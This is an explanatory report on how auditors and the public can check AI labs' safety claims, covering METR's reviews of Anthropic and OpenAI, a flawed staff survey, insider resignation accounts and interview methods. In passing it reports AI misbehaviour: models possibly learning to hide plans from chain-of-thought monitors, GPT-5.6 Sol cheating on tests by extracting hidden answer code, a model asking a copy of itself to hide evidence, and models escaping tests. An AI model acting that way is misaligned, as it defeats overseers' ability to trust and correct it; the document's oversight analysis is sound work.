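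In several questions, the reviewers asked Anthropic to confirm that it knew of no problem, such as any reason why the model's reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. An employee can answer that sincerely and still be wrong if a colleague knows of one. The question about sandbagging was better because it covered both whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform during training and whether Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it. Without the second part, a lab that had never looked could truthfully say it had seen nothing.

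METR also asked about *training pressure* on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes down a plan to cheat, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Anyone monitoring the reasoning will see the same improvement in both cases.

Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

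Anthropic probably wasn't lying, since a company trying to fool METR would be unlikely to look for evidence against its own answer. More likely, whoever answered didn't know enough about how colleagues had trained the model. The mistake came to light without a whistleblower, because METR asked for the details behind a short answer and someone had to find them.

The correction affected METR's conclusions. One of its three significant criticisms was that Opus 4 might have learned not to put bad intentions into words, particularly if training had applied pressure to its reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because the model wasn't very capable. The same wrong answer about a much more capable model could have been serious.

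METR followed up on four other subjects, with mixed results. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no sabotage-related reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. That is slightly narrower than the question, because an employee could object to a misleading report without alleging that anyone had broken the policy. The reply's value as evidence also depends on how willing staff are to complain. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

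### One interview

METR also tried to check the checklist against what individual employees believed. It asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers. Because employees who have read the answers may repeat them, METR learns more from a matching account by someone who hasn't.

Anthropic agreed and posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately and speak to them one at a time. But METR had interviewed only one person when it published its review on 28 October. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

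One interview is a very weak check. Suppose an answer is wrong and one in five of the relevant staff know it. If METR picks people at random and they speak freely, one interview has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the error, and ten have about an 89 per cent chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since they may come forward because they are worried or because they are proud of their work.

METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone could spot a false one. This is also a sensible check, and potentially a much broader one. But employees who have read the answers can no longer be interviewed blind, so the two checks conflict unless the interviews come first.

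### How five became none

By early 2026, some of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. On another set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks.

Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff about whether, within three months, the company could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher by improving its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through long tasks. None of them thought the model met this threshold, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi responded "Yikes" to the company's reliance on a staff survey, but also thought that every other company had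 a worse system.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains where the "none" came from. METR had obtained the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the answers.

The most serious problem was the choice of answers. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49 per cent. All 16 respondents could have thought there was a 30 per cent chance of the model reaching the threshold, and the result would still have been "none". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and a 30 per cent chance would do little to support that.

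Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer, which implied that the model was more capable. Anthropic messaged the five directly to clarify what they meant. Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Asking people to clarify their answers to a confusing question is reasonable, but Anthropic did it selectively. People can misread a question in either direction. Suppose five of the 16 people surveyed think the model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer no, while two of the other eleven misread it and answer yes. The count is still five. If the company then questions only the five who answered yes, the two who misread the question will change their answers, but the two mistaken noes will remain, and the count will fall to three.

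METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the person would have answered no. METR thought the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one gave no direct answer.

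Respondents could also tell fairly easily from the questionnaire which answer would be convenient. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and its introduction told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs to deciding whether ASL-4 applied. The table with the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these cues a minor issue, along with the small sample. It was more concerned by evidence from its own 2025 trial that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. The 16 respondents' estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

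Anthropic had made some effort to get a fair sample. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this one included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. That should reduce the influence of enthusiasts, but people who have used a model less may also know less about what it could do with better tools. METR wanted Anthropic to report how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had.

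The company had also disclosed the five original answers in the Opus 4.6 system card. A careful reader of both documents could have worked out that "none" was the count after follow-up, but not that one answer was missing.

In its May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In a March review of another Anthropic report on the same model, METR (2026) had also given weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident.

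Evidence from public use comes too late to help a lab decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't exist for models the lab uses only internally. In those cases, a reviewer who finds the company's evidence inadequate may have little other evidence to use.

METR wrote a second version of its review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It expected the company to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used to describe the scaffolding improvements but the Risk Report had left out.

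### The next survey

In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and that four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it asked people to clarify their answers, as they had after follow-up in the previous survey, but it didn't ask.

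METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections to the Risk Report two weeks before the system card came out. The criticism may have influenced the change, or Anthropic may have been short of time. Either way, readers got both the unwelcome answers and the company's reason for doubting them, so they could judge for themselves.

The survey also mattered less to the decision. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't dramatically accelerate its research mainly because staff used it extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic believed the judgement was well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to make clear to others.

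For an outsider, the officer's account is in some ways worse evidence than a flawed survey. The officer was relaying and interpreting what employees had said, which added another possible source of error. Readers could see how many of the 18 dissented, but not how many people the officer had spoken to or how many of them had disagreed.

Anthropic did give readers some of the underlying material. In one session, the model wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Readers can see that these are bad mistakes without relying on an employee's opinion. But Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they are poor evidence of how often it makes such mistakes.

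Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so there was also no record of general public use to compare with the officer's judgement. Outside review would have been one substitute. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should next time.

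### When the test stops working

METR has continued to ask companies about their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. OpenAI updated its answers to the pilot's questionnaire in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

By then, METR's own test was far less useful than it had been for GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond its competitors, based on the long-term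 trend and other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

METR had a usable measurement for GPT-5 and used OpenAI's information mainly to interpret it. It hardly had one for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to rely more on what the company said.

OpenAI also described incidents from its internal use of the model, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. That is fair, because companies have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents. But METR heard only about incidents that OpenAI had noticed and decided to share, so these reports are weak evidence about what the company missed.

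### Who can block a review

Companies that show METR confidential material usually get some control over what it publishes:

| Review | The company's power | What METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | To review the text before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, May 2026 | To redact sensitive information or veto publication | Anthropic redacted nothing |
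| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | To block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review |

METR considers it reasonable for companies to check for leaked secrets, and it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this was the purpose of the review. But OpenAI's legal power extended beyond that purpose, and METR warned the public not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight.

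Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let METR publish it, even though METR called the company's evidence inadequate. That is a good sign about how Anthropic used its veto in this case. The harder problem is that outsiders see only the reviews that companies allow. If a company blocked the two most critical of ten reviews, the other eight could all be accurate and still give too favourable a picture. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not veto a whole review.

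### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. The table shows the role of interviews at each level. The costs are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Whom auditors interview | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Key staff, about who is responsible for what | Any intentional concealment |
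| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how decisions are made in practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Anyone relevant | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Staff at short notice, with rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power | Completely new ways of evading detection |

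At the higher levels, auditors interview more people but depend less on any one answer, because they have more records and direct observations to compare it with. At level 2, for instance, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and read its release checklists and decision records.

In the example of the invented lab's six-day test, a level 1 auditor would probably accept the signed statement that the lab had "completed all required testing". A level 2 auditor would discover the early stop if the sampled logs included that test, and could then ask the engineer about it. Otherwise, the auditor would learn of it only if an interviewee mentioned it. A level 3 auditor could examine any log and question anyone involved.

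METR's evaluation of GPT-5 fits level 1 well, since it took three weeks, covered one model and relied on OpenAI's assurances. METR's ten-week review of Anthropic's sabotage report went deeper into internal documents. But METR accepted most answers without verifying them and completed only one interview, so the review was closer to level 1 than to level 2.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the necessary tools.

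They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the invented lab wouldn't let an auditor speak to the engineer or see the log, the auditor would count the refusal against the lab instead of relying on its signed statement.

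## How well have public accounts by AI lab insiders held up?

Unlike METR, which could ask Anthropic for the details behind a short answer, people who read a resignation post or an anonymous newspaper quotation usually have to wait for other evidence to come out. Enough has now come out to judge parts of several well-known accounts. The table covers seven, one of them favourable.

| Account | Main claim | Did the speaker see it? | Could outsiders check it? | How it has held up |
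|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board on dismissing Sam Altman, November 2023 | Altman wasn't candid with the board | Partly | Hardly, until a trial in 2026 | Sworn testimony supports parts of it. Altman denies trying to deceive anyone |
| Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI, May 2024 | His safety team struggled to get computing power | Yes | No, because OpenAI holds the figures | Anonymous insiders agreed |
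| Unnamed OpenAI staff on GPT-4o, July 2024 | OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a launch date | Probably some of them | Partly | A member of the testing team confirmed the tight schedule, but not that it did any harm |
| Calvin French-Owen on OpenAI, July 2025 | Many staff work on safety, mostly on practical risks | Partly | Partly | OpenAI's published reports cover those risks but don't give staff numbers |
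| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Washington should back tools for slowing AI development | It is a request, so there was nothing to see | Only the signatures | Good evidence of what the signers want |
| Jacob Coxon on leaving Anthropic, September 2026 | Staff believe AI could kill everyone, and labs are racing anyway | Yes, for colleagues' views | Yes, by asking them | Senior colleagues agreed. The danger is still a forecast |
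| David Robinson on leaving OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI sprints between launches without enough care | Yes | Partly | A favourable insider had described a similar pace |

Insiders' descriptions of events and working practices have mostly held up so far, but it is too early to judge their forecasts of catastrophe. Seven famous accounts can't show how often insiders' accounts are accurate in general, though, because people would probably have forgotten an account that quickly proved false.

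### The OpenAI board in court

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" but gave the public no examples. He returned within days. In spring 2026, many of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

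The most specific evidence about safety practice came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer when Altman was dismissed. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that checks models before release. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. According to TokenFeed, Murati contacted Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

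Murati was a good witness to this because Altman had spoken to her directly and Kwon could say what the lawyers had decided. She was a weaker witness on whether Altman knew the statement was false, since he might have misunderstood the lawyers. According to California Insider, Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and regretted "the misunderstandings". He was denying bad intent towards the board, which leaves open whether he told Murati something untrue.

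The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, claiming that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's testimony contradicts this. Lawyers' claims aren't testimony, but someone skimming the trial coverage could easily remember Molo's version.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described another lapse, in which Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think the model was very risky, but she was worried about the precedent.

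Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Toner knows firsthand what she hadn't been told. Shivon Zilis, another former board member, recalled that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her word alone would carry less weight in a case he brought. Her account is more credible because Toner, who has no such ties, described the same problem.

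Murati, Toner and another former board member, Tasha McCauley, all said that they or the board had trouble trusting Altman, but their accounts aren't fully independent. Toner said the dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow board member, came to her with concerns. Sutskever had said in an October 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo to the board came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. Part of the case against Altman therefore goes back to Murati, though Toner's discovery of ChatGPT on Twitter does not.

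Several witnesses also said things that didn't suit their own side or interests, which makes them more believable. Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify removing him. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI handled safety better than xAI. Sutskever, who estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

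Hindsight can't distort exhibits written at the time, but they may not concern safety practices. In the most famous one, a text exchange during Altman's brief removal, Altman asked whether things were going well or badly and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The exchange records the crisis but contains nothing about whether anyone skipped a safety review.

News outlets can misreport even sworn testimony. Khaleej Times reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. The rest of her testimony makes it much more likely that she accused Altman, but someone who read only the Bloomberg Government article would have had no reason to doubt it.

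The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so its verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

### Computing power and a hurried test

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power).

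Leike was well placed to make the second claim, because the head of a team knows when it can't get what it asks for. The first claim is a judgement about the whole company, including parts he didn't run. Altman made a partial concession on X, replying that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do", but he gave no figures.

OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team, as Lawfare recounts. Soon after Leike left, Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company had turned down many of the team's requests and never delivered the 20 per cent. The report supports Leike's account, though some of the sources may have been colleagues repeating a shared complaint. The pledge covered only 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the company could have given the team very little for ten months without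 strictly breaking the pledge. OpenAI's allocation records would show how much the team asked for and how much it got.

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team almost as soon as Leike and Sutskever had left. According to Lawfare, the best explanation is that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is possible, but a company might also break up a team that has just lost both its leaders and spread the work around. The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded, about half a year after it had happened. Either Campbell or the reporter got the date wrong, which people often do even when they are right about the event.

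In August 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had badly depleted the company's staff working on the safety of future systems. The article names eight of the people who had left, so anyone could check whether they had gone. Their reasons are harder to establish. The list is good evidence that the team shrank, but not that everyone on it left in protest. One of the eight, the co-founder John Schulman, said publicly that a lack of support for that safety work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

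The 2024 reports about OpenAI's GPT-4o closely resemble the dispute over the invented lab's six-day test. In July 2024, The Washington Post quoted unnamed staff who said OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that the team had completed them but that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it hadn't cut corners.

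These accounts are compatible, because staff can complete every test on a list and still have no time to investigate an odd result. In August OpenAI published its safety report on the model, rating it low risk in three of four categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI's policy allowed the release of a model rated medium. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that an analysis after the launch had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. That finding is hard to reconcile with the published rating.

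The published report is some evidence that releasing GPT-4o was a reasonable decision. It doesn't show that a week of testing was enough, because a team can rush a test and still get the right answer. The staff complained about how OpenAI had made the decision, and nobody contradicted their account of the schedule.

### An insider who liked the place

In July 2025 the software engineer Calvin French-Owen published *Reflections on OpenAI*, about his year or so there. He wrote that safety was more of a priority than online criticism of the company suggested, and that many people worked on it. In his view, they focused more on practical risks, such as political manipulation and help with bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as an AI system that seeks power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of this work.

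French-Owen helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so he saw the safety staff as a colleague on another team. OpenAI's published reports cover the practical risks he listed, which supports his description of what people worked on, but they don't show how many people did the work. Favourable accounts like this one usually get less scrutiny than critical ones. OpenAI had no need to rebut the essay, and journalists had little reason to investigate it.

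"Many people work on safety" is also a claim about effort, and it could be true at a company where the safety staff never manage to delay a launch. French-Owen's most useful detail for an outsider may be that his team, as he proudly recounted, took Codex from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks.

### Working practice and the end of the world

David Robinson described the same pace fifteen months later, in an October 2026 Atlantic essay. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. French-Owen admired the speed and Robinson thought it dangerous, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated it for the same reason. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two critics would be, though one engineer's project is a small sample of a company's launches.

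Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's main safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). His example, the Hugging Face break-in, fits his argument, but it had happened more than two months earlier, so it doesn't count as a prediction. His claim that the failures are growing in scale will be easier to test over the next year or two if labs keep disclosing them.

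OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage" and that it pauses training when it needs to slow down. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) supports the second claim, reporting that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. But that pause came after a break-in, which fits Robinson's complaint that the company waits for a failure and then responds. The break-in is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's first claim.

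Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, after four months there, got far more attention, although he reported much less about safety practice. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade". When asked the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners in future.

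Coxon's claim about what staff believe was easy to check, because colleagues could say whether he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right, and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

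That strongly confirms that senior people at Anthropic hold such beliefs. It supports the details less well, because "by the end of the decade" is much sooner than "within the next decade", and nobody polled the whole staff. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, which many people who saw the headline number probably missed.

Coxon had said that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", and a public document supports this description of how the company justifies racing. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone.

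None of this makes the forecast more likely to be true. Colleagues who share an office and read the same papers may make the same mistake. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure isn't far from that, so he could have reached it without any secret information.

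Waiting won't show whether a forecast like Hubinger's was right either. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 and everyone is alive in 2037, the outcome he considered more likely will have happened. The nearer-term parts of these warnings are easier to test. If pressure makes Anthropic "skip steps in the oversight process", as Coxon fears, its release records should show missing steps within a few model launches. Test transcripts can already confirm or refute Coxon's claim that models detecting when people are testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

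### A letter with a thousand signatures

In July 2026, staff at several frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Straits Times reports more than 1,000 signers, including Amodei, while Nolan reports more than 1,300. The figures may differ because people kept signing.

Many of the signers presumably knew things about unreleased models that the public didn't, but a recruiter's signature counts the same as a safety tester's. That month's news also gave people a reason to sign even if they had no inside knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped from internal tests and hacked companies.

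The signatures are better evidence of staff attitudes, but their meaning depends on how many people could have signed. If the labs had 13,000 eligible employees in total, 1,300 signers would be one in ten. The rest might disagree, or might never have seen the letter. Amodei also signed, so Anthropic's staff took little risk by adding their names. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of courage than an anonymous complaint would be, and may also be weaker evidence of sincerity, since it is easy to agree with the boss.

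The letter therefore makes it hard to dismiss worry about the pace of AI development as the view of a few disgruntled former employees, but it is not evidence of whether any lab ran its tests properly.

### Who leaves and who stays

Most of the critical accounts came from people who had left. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the members of an organisation grow more alike because people apply to places that suit them (attraction), the organisation hires those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition).

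Suppose a lab hires 100 people and 20 of them think its safety testing is poor. Each year 30 per cent of these critics and 10 per cent of the other staff leave. If the lab hires nobody new, the testing stays the same and nobody changes their mind, then after three years critics make up about 11 per cent of the people still there and 38 per cent of those who have left. If one in four of the departed critics speaks publicly, but only one in 50 of the other leavers, nearly nine in ten public accounts from former staff will be critical, even though only 20 per cent of everyone who saw the testing thought it was poor.

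A lab can lose dissenting staff even if nobody punishes them. When OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which worked on preparing for very advanced AI, it let the members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on the same subject, had already left, citing limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A survey of OpenAI's staff the following year would have missed them both.

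Hubinger and Marks are extremely worried about AI and still work at Anthropic, so the simple version of this theory, in which worried staff leave, doesn't fit the lab. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful lab, so it attracts people who fear AI and keeps those who think it is better to build it there than leave it to someone else. Its remaining staff may be reliable witnesses on how dangerous they think the technology is, but they are a biased sample on whether a responsible person should help build it, because those who decided against it, like Coxon, have left.

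The people who stay are also still paid by the company. An auditor can allow for these differences by asking current and former staff about the same event. If an engineer who stayed and one who resigned both say that the test stopped on day six, it no longer matters much which of them is the more typical employee.

### Attention and what it costs

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He knew about this financial loss in advance, but he could hardly have counted on the attention he received. By paddo's count, his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. His case gives little support to the suggestion, sometimes made by companies and commentators, that insiders go public for attention.

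Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the suspicion that talk of dangerously powerful AI is marketing. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he was acting against his financial interest when he criticised it just as harshly.

The critics differed in what they gave up and what they gained. Kokotajlo had been ready to lose nearly $2 million rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Leike, who had also criticised OpenAI, joined its competitor Anthropic within two weeks. Robinson left a senior job but got an essay in a national magazine. These gains and sacrifices don't determine whether Leike's claim about computing power or Kokotajlo's predictions are true.

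How insiders answer follow-up questions often reveals more about their credibility than what they gave up. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners, and added that fear within the company of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive. Someone who mainly wanted attention would have been tempted to say that Anthropic was already cutting corners. Murati could have said that she had wanted Altman gone, but she didn't. In both cases the less dramatic answer makes the rest of the account more credible.

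The same test applies to people who defend a lab. Executives also get attention, and they stand to make far more money if investors stay confident. French-Owen's praise is easier to believe because he also reported things OpenAI might not have publicized, such as how little of its safety work it published.

### Conscientious people in a careless company

Critics and admirers of the labs agree that the people who work there mean well. Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken, but in the same essay he described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Coxon considers Anthropic's efforts genuine, and Hubinger thinks the company "is trying its best".

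This praise is probably sincere and accurate, but it is weak evidence of what the companies decide. Suppose the invented lab's engineer stops the test on day six because the launch team needs a result, and carefully notes which parts are missing. The manager, who trusts the engineer, shortens the note to fit a one-page summary. The executive reads the summary, sees no objection and approves the launch. The lab has then released a model it didn't finish testing, even though all three people did their jobs conscientiously.

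Incentives can have the same effect even when everyone knows all the facts. Ten engineers might each prefer a longer test but carry on because they expect that objecting alone would change nothing and that someone less careful would take over the work. Labs similarly argue that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less responsible rival. Marks said that this fear and commercial pressure are why companies keep building systems that their own developers think could cause human extinction.

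Good colleagues still make some failures less likely. Outright fraud is harder to organise among people who would refuse to take part, and conscientious staff are more likely to write down what went wrong. The argument that a bad company can have good employees can also become impossible to disprove. If critics conclude that a company is bad whether its employees are good or bad, no testimony about character could count in a lab's favour.

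Outsiders could check testimony about decisions. An employee who says "my colleagues care deeply about safety" can usually name a time when that care changed what the company did, if there was one. For example, an employee might remember that a tester asked for four more days last spring, that the launch was delayed, and who agreed to the delay. An outsider could then look for the original launch date in the company's calendar.

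## How should interviews and surveys at an AI lab be run?

People rarely volunteer dates and names, so an interviewer has to find the right people and ask questions that bring out these details. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the invented lab cut its ten-day test short. The steps below are in the order the auditor would take them.

### Choosing whom to ask

The auditor should start with a complete list of staff, including their teams, roles and levels, and choose interviewees from it without the lab's help. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses safety culture at a troubled nuclear plant, it asks for full organisation charts with contact details, and its assessors pick people at random. For narrower inquiries, the NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) recommends interviewing people in groups of 8 to 12 from the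 same team, with supervisors in separate groups. Inspectors aim to hear from 10 to 20 per cent of each team, or to continue until they learn nothing new.

It is better to interview everyone on a small team that does crucial work, and to sample from larger groups such as engineering. If two of a lab's eight safety testers know that a test stopped early, and the auditor interviews two testers at random, there is a 54 per cent chance of missing both. Interviewing the whole team also protects anyone who speaks up, because managers can't narrow down the source by finding out who was interviewed.

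The auditor should not replace busy people on the list with whoever is free. *Using Structured Interviewing Techniques* (Bedarf and Litkowski, 1991), a guide for US government auditors, gives an example of a strict rule for replacing people. If nobody answered the phone, the interviewer had to call four times over two days before moving to the next name. The auditor should also record refusals, since people who decline may have different things to say from people who agree.

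Volunteers are still worth hearing, because one of them may know about a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The NRC invites anyone at the plant to contact its team. But the auditor should count volunteers' answers separately, because those answers can't show how common a view is.

The list should also include contractors and former staff who left in the past two years or so, whatever their reasons for leaving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the contractors may have been better placed than most employees to notice the gap.

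### Who is in the room and who keeps the notes

Interviews should come before staff see any answers the company has given, which is why METR asked to speak to Anthropic employees who hadn't read its checklist. The auditor should also interview people individually before any group discussion, and ask whether anyone has briefed them, since a shared briefing could explain why several people use the same unusual phrase.

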